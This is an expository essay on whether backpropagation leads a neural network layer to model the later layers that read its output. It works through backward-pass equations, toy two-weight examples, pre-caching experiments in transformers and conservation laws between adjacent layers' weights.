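# Does backpropagation teach a layer to model how the next layer reads it?

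## Layers, readers and three meanings of "model"

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. What it computes depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. As the program works through examples, a procedure measures how wrong each output was and moves every weight in every layer slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. The direction for a weight in an early layer depends on what the later layers do with that layer's output, so over many steps each layer adapts to the layers after it. It is less clear whether an early layer comes to contain something like a description of the later ones or only ends up with weights that happen to work well with them.

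### From input to loss

A layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the program multiplies the activations in the previous layer by the weights on the connections, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the total through a simple nonlinear function (a common choice replaces negative totals with zero). The activations in any layer are therefore functions of those in the layer before, which are functions of those before them, and so on back to the input, as *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) spells out. With the constants left out,

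$$z_\ell = \sigma(W_\ell \, z_{\ell-1}),$$

where $z_\ell$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$, $W_\ell$ is the table of weights leading into that layer, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The list $z_\ell$ is the layer's representation of the input. One run from input to output is a forward pass.

The loss is a single number that measures how bad the output was. For example, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the piece that came next. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes when a weight or activation changes slightly, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradient for all the weights at once. It starts at the output and works backwards, and at each neuron it adds up the error signals from the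 next layer, each weighted by the strength of the connection, as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) describes.

Backpropagation is older, but Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) established it for neural networks in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They write in the abstract that hidden units, the neurons between input and output, "come to represent important features of the task domain". This claim is about the task and leaves open whether hidden units also come to represent anything about one another.

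### One neuron and the weights on either side of it

One layer reads another only in the sense that it takes the other's representation as input and computes with it. Every later layer that does this is a reader of the earlier one.

*Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) describes neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ as having two lists of weights: an incoming row, through which it receives the layer below, and an outgoing column, through which the next layer reads its activation. Suppose the layer below passes on the numbers (3, 1) and the incoming row is (2, −1). The weighted sum is 5, and so is the activation. If the next layer has three neurons and the outgoing column is (0.5, −1, 0), those neurons receive 2.5, −5 and 0 from neuron $j$, which raises the first neuron's input, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. The 5 has no meaning by itself,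 because the incoming row determines which inputs produce it and the outgoing column determines how it affects the next layer.

The column sits in $W_{\ell+1}$, the next layer's table of weights, so it is part of the reader's computation and not of neuron $j$'s. During training, though, the row and the column affect each other. Dandi and colleagues show from the exact gradients that the column helps determine how strongly each example changes the row, and that the activation the row produces helps determine how the column changes.

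The loss constrains the row and column only as a pair. Doubling the row to (4, −2) and halving the column to (0.25, −0.5, 0) raises the activation to 10, but the next layer still receives 2.5, −5 and 0. If the activation function only sets negative totals to zero, this holds for every input. The two networks then give identical outputs, so the loss itself is the same for both.

A layer in a transformer, the design behind current language models, has many readers. The model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a running vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers move information between tokens' streams, and the MLP layers between them work on each token separately. Both kinds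 read the stream through one linear projection and write to it by adding the result of another. Adding leaves earlier contributions in place, so layer 30 can still read what layer 3 wrote unless a layer in between cancels it.

A researcher can calculate how much a later layer reads from an earlier one. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one and call the product "virtual weights". If the product is zero, nothing the earlier layer writes reaches the later one directly. They also point out that many neurons share the stream. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and as many neurons have yet to read from it. Layers can keep their outputs separate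 by using different directions in the stream, but only if the later layers' weights pick out the right ones.

### Fit, explicit model, anticipation

People who say that a layer "models" the layers after it may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest claim is fit, meaning that the layer's weights suit its reader. Neuron $j$ fits if its row detects something useful and its column passes the result to the right places. The layer can fit its reader without representing anything about the reader.

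In *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism*, an essay on human knowledge, von Glasersfeld writes, "A key fits if it opens the lock," and adds that the fit is a capacity of the key and not of the lock. Keys of quite different shapes can open the same door. A card listing the heights of the pins inside the lock can't open the door, but a locksmith can use the card, unlike the key, to cut a new key, work out whether a stranger's key would turn, or describe the lock over the telephone.

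A key carries information about its lock, since a person who measures the teeth can work out roughly where the pins must be. An engineer who studies a layer's weights may likewise infer something about its reader. Although the person measuring the key can use this information, the key does not work by using it.

An explicit model of the reader, the counterpart of the locksmith's card, consists of activations, present during the forward pass, that represent what the reader does or will do and that the network uses as such. The condition about use matters most because later activations are functions of earlier ones, so an observer with a good enough predictor can always forecast something about a later layer from an earlier one. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the text is in French, and the next layer responds by raising the probability of French words. The neuron's activity predicts the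 next layer's behaviour very well, but the neuron is still a French detector. To count as a model of the reader, an activation would have to feed some computation that depends on what the reader is going to do, for example one that weakens the layer's output in sentences where the next layer is about to overcorrect.

Even then the distinction is hard to make, because a layer could weaken its output in the right sentences through well-suited weights alone. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on whether language models can observe their own states, describes the same difficulty with an animal trained to make a sound when it sees red. The animal may be responding to the apple in front of it or to a representation of its own experience of red, and its behaviour looks the same either way. The essay allows that the difficulty is partly conceptual, since there may be no clear theoretical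 boundary between the two cases.

Anticipation is a claim about training, not about any one forward pass. The reader's weights change during training, and a layer that anticipated this would write what a later version of its reader could use, even where the present version cannot. A layer can keep up with a changing reader without anticipation if each update adjusts it to the reader as it is at that step. Predicting later words in a text is a separate matter, since it concerns the data and not the reader. A network could contain an explicit model of its present readers without anticipating how they will change, so a finding in favour of one claim does not establish the other.

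### What reaches a layer from above

The formula for $z_\ell$ uses only the layer's own weights and the activations from below. It does not include the next layer's weights, $W_{\ell+1}$, or its activations, $z_{\ell+1}$. This is also true of transformers. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, illustrate a consequence with a short dialogue. Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash first interprets this as a river bank, but when the user asks whether Fred will find a cash machine there, it answers that he very likely will. Their explanation rests on earlier work with a smaller model, Gemma2-9B, in which the shallow layers left the word ambiguous and only the deep layers settled on the river meaning. When the model processes later words, its shallow layers have no access to that interpretation. They note that newer models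 make this mistake much less often, but there is still no path from deep layers to shallow ones.

Later layers have one indirect route back to earlier ones. When a language model writes text, it picks a token, and that token enters at the bottom as the next input. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, put this route's capacity at about 17 bits per step for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An early layer can therefore receive a little information about what the later layers computed one token ago.

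Some transformers are designed to send more information from deeper layers back to shallower ones. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) let every layer use past representations from any depth, whereas a standard transformer allows only those from lower layers. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), each part of a layer attends to the previous token's outputs from its own depth upwards. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) examines ways of returning deep states to shallower layers in a model whose weights stay frozen. Feedback can help a lot. On a task that requires keeping track of a sequence of reshufflings, Tirosh and colleagues found that an ordinary two-layer transformer performed at chance from 12 steps on, while a two-layer version with feedback solved every 12-step sequence. These designs are exceptions to the rule about activations, but they still don't give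 a layer access to its reader's weights. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, is a stranger case because a layer's readers on the next round include the layer itself.

Backpropagation sends information about a layer's readers down to it. It computes each activation's sensitivity, the rate at which the network's output changes with that activation, which depends on the weights of every layer above. But this information arrives after the forward pass, as a change to the weights, so no activation ever contains it. Unless a prompt states the network's own parameters, anything a layer has about its readers must therefore have been stored by training in its own weights or those of the layers below. If an engineer replaces the next layer of a trained feedforward network, the layer before it will still compute the same thing on the same input.

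### Why the difference matters

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often try to establish what a representation stands for. A common tool is the probe, a small model trained to decode some quantity from a layer's activations. If layers merely fit their readers, a successful probe shows that the information is present but not what the network does with it, which depends on weights in later layers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) shows that a network can contain information and still fail to use it correctly. He asked six open language models, each with and without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. He also tested true and false statements that contained a negation.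 Probes decoded the truth almost perfectly in every model, yet several of the models without assistant training did not use it in their answers. After assistant training, they did. If a layer instead had an explicit model of its reader, some activations would be about the network rather than the text, and a researcher who assumed that every activation was about the input would mislabel them.

The other reason concerns what language models say about themselves. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that training gives them little use for self-knowledge, because they learn mostly by predicting text that others wrote, and a good model of people helps with that more than a good model of themselves. If backpropagation produced explicit models of later layers, this argument would have a gap, because language models would have some self-knowledge that nobody had trained them to have. If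 backpropagation only fits each layer to the later ones, a language model's fluent account of its own workings has to draw on something else, such as the many human descriptions of thinking in its training data.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, counts a process as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A fluent account would not be enough. A layer's explicit model of its reader could in principle supply such information, but the information would also have to reach the output. If layer 10 held a model of layer 11, that model could reach the output only through layer 11 and the layers above it, and those layers would need weights that turn it into words.

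## What the gradient tells a layer about the next one

The layers that read a layer's output influence it only through changes to its weights. The equations of backpropagation specify exactly what those changes contain.

### The backward pass, one layer at a time

Take a network with $L$ layers and a single number $\hat f$ as its output. Each neuron in layer $\ell$ first adds up its weighted inputs, and the list of these totals is $h_\ell = W_\ell z_{\ell-1}$. Let $g^\ell$ be the list of sensitivities at the totals, so that entry $j$ is the rate at which the output changes with the total of neuron $j$. For the last layer this is easy to write down, because the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, with weights $a_L$. For every layer below, Dandi and colleagues compute the sensitivities from those of the layer above. Without a constant that depends on the layers' widths, their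 equations are

$$g^L = \sigma'(h_L)\odot a_L,\qquad g^\ell = \sigma'(h_\ell)\odot\left(W_{\ell+1}^{\top}\, g^{\ell+1}\right),$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The second equation applies the next layer's connections in reverse. For each neuron in layer $\ell$, it adds up the sensitivities of the neurons that receive its output, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and scales the sum by the slope of the nonlinear function. If that function sets negative totals to zero, its slope is 1 for a positive total and 0 for a negative one, so an example that gives a neuron a negative total contributes nothing to the update of its incoming weights. The equation includes the next layer's weights, $W_{\ell+1}$, which do not appear in the formula for $z_\ell$.

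Sensitivities become weight changes once the error comes in. Let the loss be half the squared error, and write $\Delta = y - \hat f$ for the gap between the correct answer and the output. For neuron $j$, with incoming row $w_j$ and outgoing column $\omega_j$, gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

$$\dot w_j = \mathbb E\left[\Delta\,\sigma'(h_j)\,\langle \omega_j, g^{\ell+1}\rangle\, z_{\ell-1}\right],\qquad \dot\omega_j = \mathbb E\left[\Delta\, z_j\, g^{\ell+1}\right].$$

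Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over the training examples, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

The neuron from the previous section had the row (2, −1), received (3, 1), and passed an activation of 5 to three readers through the column (0.5, −1, 0). Suppose the readers' sensitivities on this example are (0.4, 0.1, 2) and $\Delta$ is 1. The bracket is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.1, so the row changes in proportion to 0.1 × (3, 1), which is (0.3, 0.1). The column changes in proportion to 5 × (0.4, 0.1, 2), which is (2, 0.5, 10). The third reader has the largest sensitivity, but it doesn't affect the row's change because its entry in the column is zero. That entry grows fastest, so the third reader will affect the row's change at the next step.

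On each example, everything above neuron $j$ affects the update to its row through a single number. A column of (0.25, 0, 0) would also have given 0.1, and the row would have changed in the same way. The sensitivities vary across examples, so a row updated thousands of times reflects far more of its readers than any one update does. But every update is a multiple of $z_{\ell-1}$, the activations from the layer below. Under plain gradient descent, the finished row is therefore its random starting value plus a weighted sum of inputs the layer received during training, and the readers determine only the size and sign of each input's coefficient.

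Ororbia, Mali and colleagues (2018), in *Conducting Credit Assignment by Aligning Local Distributed Representations*, prove that backpropagation amounts to giving every layer a target. The top layer's target is the correct answer. For each layer below, the target is the layer's current output minus the gradient of the next layer's loss with respect to that output, and the layer's loss is half the squared distance to its target. A single gradient step on all these local losses equals one step of backpropagation. A layer's target is a slightly better output for this example, given the next layer as it stands. The target has one entry per neuron in the layer, and no entry describes the next layer. The layer may be unable to reach its target. For example, a layer that sets negative totals to zero can't output −0.2. Ororbia and colleagues count unreachable targets as a weakness of backpropagation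 and propose a training method that picks only reachable ones.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network with a reader has one early weight $w$ and one later weight $a$, and its output is

$$\hat y = a\,w\,x.$$

The early layer computes $wx$ and the reader multiplies the result by $a$. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient on $w$ is $(\hat y - y)\,a\,x$. Let $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, and try several readers:

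| Reader's weight $a$ | Output $\hat y$ | $\hat y - y$ | Gradient on $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.375 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | −1.25 | +0.625 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.375 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so $w$ rises if $a$ is 0.5 and falls, by a larger amount, if $a$ is −0.5. The input and the correct answer are the same in both cases, and $w$ starts at the same value, so the difference in the sign and size of the update comes from the next layer's weight, $a$. If $a$ is zero, the early layer gets no update, even though the output is quite wrong.

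The first and last rows have the same gradient but different readers. The reader of 1.5 passes on three times as much of the early layer's output as the reader of 0.5 and leaves a third of the error. Nobody could tell from the gradient alone which reader produced it.

If $a$ stays at 0.5 and training continues, $w$ settles at 2. If $a$ stays at −0.5, it settles at −2. In general it approaches $1/a$, and an engineer who knows the task can therefore work out the reader's weight from the early one, just as a person can work out the pins of a lock from the teeth of its key. The early layer's activation is then $2x$ or $-2x$. It varies with the input and with nothing else, so the network contains information about the reader without any activation that stands for it. (In ordinary training $a$ changes at the same time as $w$, so $w$ approaches a moving target.)

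### A spare unit that forecasts the reader

Now give the network a spare unit and let its job be to predict the reader. The unit computes $p = ux$, and a weight $b$ carries it to the output:

$$\hat y = a\,w\,x + b\,p .$$

The reader's contribution is $awx$, which is 0.25 when $a$ and $w$ are both 0.5 and $x$ is 1. The unit is a perfect forecaster if $u = 0.25$. Its two weights change at the rates

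$$\dot u = \mathbb E[\Delta\, b\, x],\qquad \dot b = \mathbb E[\Delta\, p].$$

While $b$ is zero, $u$ gets no gradient, because nothing the unit computes reaches the output. Training therefore won't improve the unit, however well or badly it predicts. The outgoing weight $b$ does get a gradient, which depends on the average product of $p$ and the remaining error, and $b$ takes the sign of that average. Neither formula compares $p$ with what the reader does.

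With the numbers above, $\Delta$ is 0.75. A perfect forecaster with $u = 0.25$ raises $b$ at a rate of 0.1875, while a poor forecaster with $u = 1$, whose prediction is four times too high, raises it at 0.75. Once $b$ is no longer zero, $u$ starts to drift away from the correct forecast. Suppose $a$ and $w$ stay fixed, each step has size 1, and the unit begins as a perfect forecaster with $b = 0$. The first step raises $b$ to 0.1875 and leaves $u$ unchanged. The second raises $u$ from 0.25 to about 0.38, because a larger $p$ brings the output closer to the correct answer. The reader's contribution is still 0.25, so the first update to $u$ makes the forecast worse.

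A single example can't separate the size of $p$ from its correlation with the error, so consider four, with a second input $s$ that the main path doesn't use. The correct answer is $x + 0.5s$, and the main path has already learned its best weight, so that it outputs $x$:

| $x$ | $s$ | Correct answer | Reader's output | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
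| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

A spare unit with $p = x$ predicts the reader's output perfectly on all four examples, but its outgoing weight stays at zero because the average product of its activation and the remaining error is zero. For a spare unit with $p = s$, this average is 0.5, so the network starts to use the unit immediately, even though the unit predicts nothing about the reader.

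The zero in the first case follows from the reader's own training. Once $a$ has stopped changing, the average of $\Delta$ times the reader's input must be zero. Multiplying by $a$ shows that the average of $\Delta$ times the reader's contribution is also zero, and a perfect forecast equals that contribution. This exact cancellation requires a linear reader right before the output. With nonlinear readers, a forecast may happen to correlate with the error. Its outgoing weight will then grow because of that correlation, as would the weight of any other unit with the same correlation.

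Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, makes a forecaster harder to learn. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, an unused weight loses one part in 100,000 per step and halves after about 69,000 steps. The incoming weight of an unread forecaster therefore shrinks towards zero. If $u$ and $b$ are both small, they can grow together only if the average product of the error and $x$ is larger in size than the decay coefficient. In the table that average is zero, so both weights shrink towards zero.

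The same holds in networks of any size. In *GradMax*, Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2022) derive the gradients for neurons added to a network during training. The gradient on a new neuron's incoming weights contains its outgoing weights as a factor, and the gradient on the outgoing weights contains its activation. If either set of weights is zero, the other gets no gradient, and if both are zero, neither ever changes. This is also why backpropagation can't train a network whose weights all start at zero, as Ororbia and colleagues point out. Evci and colleagues set the incoming weights to zero so that the new neuron doesn't disturb the output, and choose the outgoing weights that give the incoming ones the largest possible gradient. They calculate the outgoing weights from the average product of the next layer's error signals and the previous layer's activations. In tests where a small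 network was trained to copy a larger one, this gave a lower training loss than random outgoing weights.

An older method trains the incoming weights before the neuron has any outgoing ones. *The Recurrent Cascade-Correlation Architecture* describes how it starts from a network without hidden units and, whenever the error stops improving, trains a pool of candidate units whose outputs don't yet connect to anything. Since backpropagation would give such candidates no gradient, they need an objective of their own. In *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* this is to maximise

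$$S=\sum_o\Big|\sum_p (V_p-\bar V)(E_{p,o}-\bar E_o)\Big|,$$

where $V_p$ is the candidate's value on example $p$, $E_{p,o}$ is the remaining error at output $o$, and the bars mark averages. Anyone designing an objective for an unconnected unit could have asked it to predict other units. This one asks only for covariance with the error, the same quantity that drives $b$.

*Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (de Lambilly and Duffner, 2026) also gives a practical example of new neurons that never became useful. Its image classifier repeatedly gains neurons during training and loses weights that aren't useful enough. Every weight has a gate, and the loss includes a penalty for each open gate. At first, de Lambilly and Duffner set the weights from new neurons to existing ones to zero, to avoid feeding "garbage" to trained neurons. Training then removed all the new neurons, because they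 added to the penalty without helping the trained weights. Giving the new neurons random outgoing weights instead solved the problem. The penalty isn't weight decay, but it had the effect that the two-weight example suggests any penalty on unused weights would have.

Engineers start almost all networks with random outgoing weights, so the next layer reads every unit at least slightly, and the unit's incoming weights move from the first step. The stronger part of the argument is therefore the one about accuracy. A layer's forecast of the next layer survives training only if some later weight uses it to lower the loss, because the gradient doesn't reward accuracy itself. A layer could still develop an explicit model of the next one, since a forecast and the weights that use it might develop together, each making the other slightly more useful. Researchers have tested in language models whether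 gradient descent can build features whose only use is in some later computation.

### Credit from later tokens

A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, and at each position it predicts the next token. Through attention, later positions also read the vectors of earlier ones. What the model computes at position 5 can therefore help with the prediction of token 6, or with that of token 20, or with both. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the two kinds of credit by writing the gradient as

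$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j ,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights at work in position $i$. The terms with $j = i$ are credit for the immediate prediction. Those with $j > i$ are credit for later use.

Researchers already knew that a model's activations carry information about tokens several steps ahead. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the model computes features at one position because later positions will need them, even if they are irrelevant to the next token. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help most with the next token are also the ones that help at later positions, which reuse them. To distinguish the two, they trained "myopic" models, deleting all the gradient terms with $j > i$. Later positions in a myopic model can still use the features computed at earlier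 ones, but the losses at later positions no longer change how the earlier positions compute those features. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching helps.

One synthetic task requires a model to compute values at one position for use at later ones. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. The correct answer is $x_n$ when the switch is off and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers when it is on. A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing $\sin(10x_n)$ in layer 1 at every position, although the answer at that position doesn't depend on it, and adding up ten stored values in layer 2 when the switch is on. Ordinary training found this solution. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's scaled loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always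 answering zero. Even with the switch on only 1% of the time, when about nine in ten of the stored sines were never needed, the ordinary model reached 0.096 and the myopic one 1.10. A linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the ordinary model's first layer. The probe can't have computed the sine from $x_n$, because a linear function of $x_n$ has almost no correlation with it.

On natural text the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A version that couldn't read earlier positions at all reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model that took its past vectors from the frozen ordinary model and could use all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26,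 so helping later positions had reduced the ordinary model's next-token accuracy very little. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of the benefit that later positions get from earlier ones.

When they repeated the comparison with the Pythia models, the gap widened with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their dataset of 10 million sequences was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so all the Pythia runs, including the myopic ones, started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way. The gap may therefore partly reflect how much myopic training damages existing features, and larger models may have more features to damage.

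### Which gradient produced which feature

A difference in loss can show that credit from later positions matters, but not which features it produces. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trace individual features, which they define as directions in the residual stream at one layer and position. They split the training gradient for a feature into three components that add up exactly to the whole. The direct component runs from the next-token loss back through that point in the stream. The pre-cached component also runs through that point, but comes from the losses at later positions. The third component, circuit sharing, is the rest of the gradient, which bypasses the point but can still shape the feature because all positions share the same weights. For example, if a feature is useful at position 20 and the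 model learns to compute it there, the same weights will tend to compute it at position 5 too.

Rofin and colleagues measure what each component contributed by training a model twice. After the first run, they fit probes to find the feature's direction in the finished network. The second run starts from the same weights and uses the same examples in the same order. At each step of this run, they calculate how far each component moves the feature towards its final form, and they add up these amounts over the run.

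They also tested the effect of removing components. In a toy task called Conditioned Majority, a model is given ten random tokens and must then output the token that most often followed "A". The natural solution has two stages. Layer 1 marks every token that comes right after an A, and layer 2 counts the marked tokens. The marks don't help with any prediction during the first ten positions, because the tokens are random. Ordinary models got the first answer right 99% of the time, compared with 76% for myopic models, which are trained without credit from later positions. Without that credit, training couldn't build the marking stage. Myopic models with ordinary weight sharing scored 100% on a simpler task, finding the most frequent token, which needs only one stage of attention.

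The mark is a good test of what the gradient from a later layer produces, because it is useful only to a later layer at a later position, and the gradient created it for that use. Even so, the mark represents a fact about the text, that the previous token was an A. The stored sines also represent facts about the text, since they are functions of the input. In both tasks the early layer supplies what the later layer needs, and none of the features the researchers identified represents what the later layer will do with it. However, they weren't looking for such features, and both tasks can be solved without them.

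The attribution results for Conditioned Majority were less consistent. In models with one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest, the pre-cached component clearly produced the mark. Models with ordinary weight sharing showed no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that these models learned a less robust shortcut.

They turned next to OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Earlier researchers had found that probes can recover the state of the board from such models, but that this picture of the board is fragile. Rofin and colleagues sorted the occupied squares by whether flipping a piece would change the set of legal next moves. Probes recovered the relevant squares better at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. The 95% confidence intervals for each component's total contribution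 were:

| Component | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero, as it should be. The model still learns them, partly because later moves will depend on them, but more because it shares its weights across positions. The figures come from one training run and cover the 16 central squares, and Rofin and colleagues call the results for individual squares noisy.

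They also trained four-layer language models on simple children's stories. The myopic models did much worse, with a loss of 3.29 against 2.53, a gap about six times as large as the one Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2. These models were far smaller than GPT-2, so the benefit of pre-caching doesn't simply increase with size. The data and the length of training also differed (1,000 steps on 256,000 texts), and no experiment has separated these causes. Parts of speech and grammatical relations came mainly from the direct component, and probes recovered them about equally well from myopic models. Of the features they studied, only a token's position in the original story had a larger pre-cached component than direct component in the middle layers.

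Retraining a large model twice takes too much computation, so for Gemma 2 2B they used an approximation. They took 14,565 features from layer 15, found with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features. They switched off each feature where it was most active and divided the change in later predictions by the change in the next prediction. The ratio ran from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. A feature for class and method definitions in programs had the highest ratio, which makes sense because a definition affects code many tokens later. The ratio describes only the finished model, so it doesn't show which gradients built the feature during training.

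Rofin and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma's activations to predict tokens up to five steps beyond the next one, and checked which features the probes relied on. Features with a high ratio, which mostly affect later predictions, contributed less to these forecasts than features with a low ratio. Most of the information about upcoming tokens was therefore in features that serve the immediate prediction, which fits the breadcrumbs explanation. So a probe that can predict later tokens from an activation is weak evidence that training put that information there for later use, and the same is true of a probe that predicts the next layer.

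How far ahead the activations carry information also depends on the data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its first output shares with the tokens it later produces. On artificial grammars, the shared information was mostly about the next few tokens and faded after that. On path-finding problems, where an early step is right only if the later steps succeed, it stayed high for much later tokens.

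### From later tokens to later layers

These experiments concern readers at later positions, and only some of the results apply to the next layer up. But in both cases the gradient reaches a feature through the sensitivities of whatever reads it, and the experiments show that this is enough to create features with no immediate use.

Each position has its own next-token loss, but in ordinary training a middle layer has no loss of its own, so its gradient includes no credit for immediate use. The gradient shapes layer 3 of a 50-layer model only through that layer's effect on later computation. A myopic layer 3 would have nothing to learn from unless an engineer gave it a separate loss. The closest counterpart to a myopic model is therefore a network that learns one layer at a time from the bottom up.

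Dandi and colleagues compare a bottom-up method with one that adds corrections from the upper layers. In the bottom-up method, each layer picks out directions in its input that correlate with the correct labels. The corrected method first reweights the examples using the upper layers' sensitivities, then has the lower layer look for correlations again, so the information from above still gives the lower layer a direction in its input. They construct a task in which the original correlations don't reveal some relevant directions, but the reweighted ones do. The corrected method was also more accurate at the same layer widths on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Both methods are simplified substitutes for gradient training, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary networks.

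Circuit sharing mostly doesn't carry over from positions to layers. It was the largest source of the squares that OthelloGPT tracked without immediate need, and it depends on all positions using the same weights. Layers in an ordinary transformer have separate weights, so a feature that layer 20 learns to compute doesn't appear in layer 10 as a side effect. It would in a looped transformer, which runs the same layers on every round.

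At position 5 the later tokens are uncertain, and a good guess about them can help the model prepare. Layer 11, by contrast, applies fixed weights to a stream that layer 10 has just written to, and the only new information it receives comes from earlier positions through attention. Using neurons in layer 10 to predict what layer 11 will compute would duplicate work that layer 11 is about to do anyway.

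## How the weights of adjacent layers come to match

In the previous section's two-weight network, the early weight $w$ adapted to the reader's weight $a$, which stayed fixed. Ordinary training changes both weights at once, so the layer and its reader adapt to each other. In simple networks, we can calculate the outcome exactly.

### What training keeps constant

Gradient flow is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. Under gradient flow, the two weights change at the rates

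$$\dot w=\mathbb E[\Delta\,a\,x],\qquad \dot a=\mathbb E[\Delta\,w\,x].$$

Multiplying the rate of $w$ by $w$ and the rate of $a$ by $a$ gives the same quantity, $\mathbb E[\Delta\,a\,w\,x]$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2-w^2\right)=2a\dot a-2w\dot w=0.$$

The difference between the squares keeps its starting value whatever the data. In the earlier example, $x$ and $y$ are 1 and $w$ starts at 0.5. If $a$ also starts at 0.5, the difference is zero and both weights end at 1. If $a$ starts at 1.5, the difference is 2, and training ends with $a$ at about 1.55 and $w$ at about 0.64. If $a$ starts at −0.5, the two weights have the same size but opposite signs, so both shrink to zero and the network never learns anything. Even the slightest difference in their starting sizes would keep training from getting stuck there.

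*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves the same law for every neuron in a deep network: gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared lengths of the neuron's incoming row and outgoing column. The neuron from the earlier sections had the row (2, −1), with a squared length of 5, and the column (0.5, −1, 0), with a squared length of 1.25. In the example above, the row changed in proportion to (0.3, 0.1) and the column in proportion to (2, 0.5, 10). Although these changes are very different, both squared lengths grow at the same rate, which is 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1 for the row and 2 × (1 − 0.5 + 0) = 1 for the column.

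The law holds because doubling a neuron's row and halving its column leaves the output unchanged. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) show that the gradient is always perpendicular to a direction in which the loss stays the same. Gradient flow therefore never moves the weights along such a direction, and each such direction has a quantity that stays constant. They compare this with Noether's theorem, which derives the conservation laws of physics from symmetries.

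A stronger law holds in a linear network, one without nonlinear functions. Define a table with one entry for each pair of a neuron above layer $\ell$ and a neuron below it:

$$C_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\Delta\,g^{\ell+1}z_{\ell-1}^{\top}\right].$$

Each entry is the average product of the error, the upper neuron's sensitivity and the lower neuron's activation. In a linear network, the updates to the layer and its reader are

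$$\dot W_\ell=W_{\ell+1}^{\top}C_\ell,\qquad \dot W_{\ell+1}=C_\ell W_\ell^{\top},$$

so $W_{\ell+1}^{\top}\dot W_{\ell+1}$ and $\dot W_\ell W_\ell^{\top}$ are equal. Adding the transposes gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_{\ell+1}^{\top}W_{\ell+1}-W_\ell W_\ell^{\top}\right)=0.$$

Each entry of $W_\ell W_\ell^\top$ is the dot product of two neurons' incoming weights, and the corresponding entry of $W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}$ is the dot product of their outgoing weights. If all the weights start near zero, the two matrices stay nearly equal during training, so neurons that detect similar things must have similar effects on the next layer.

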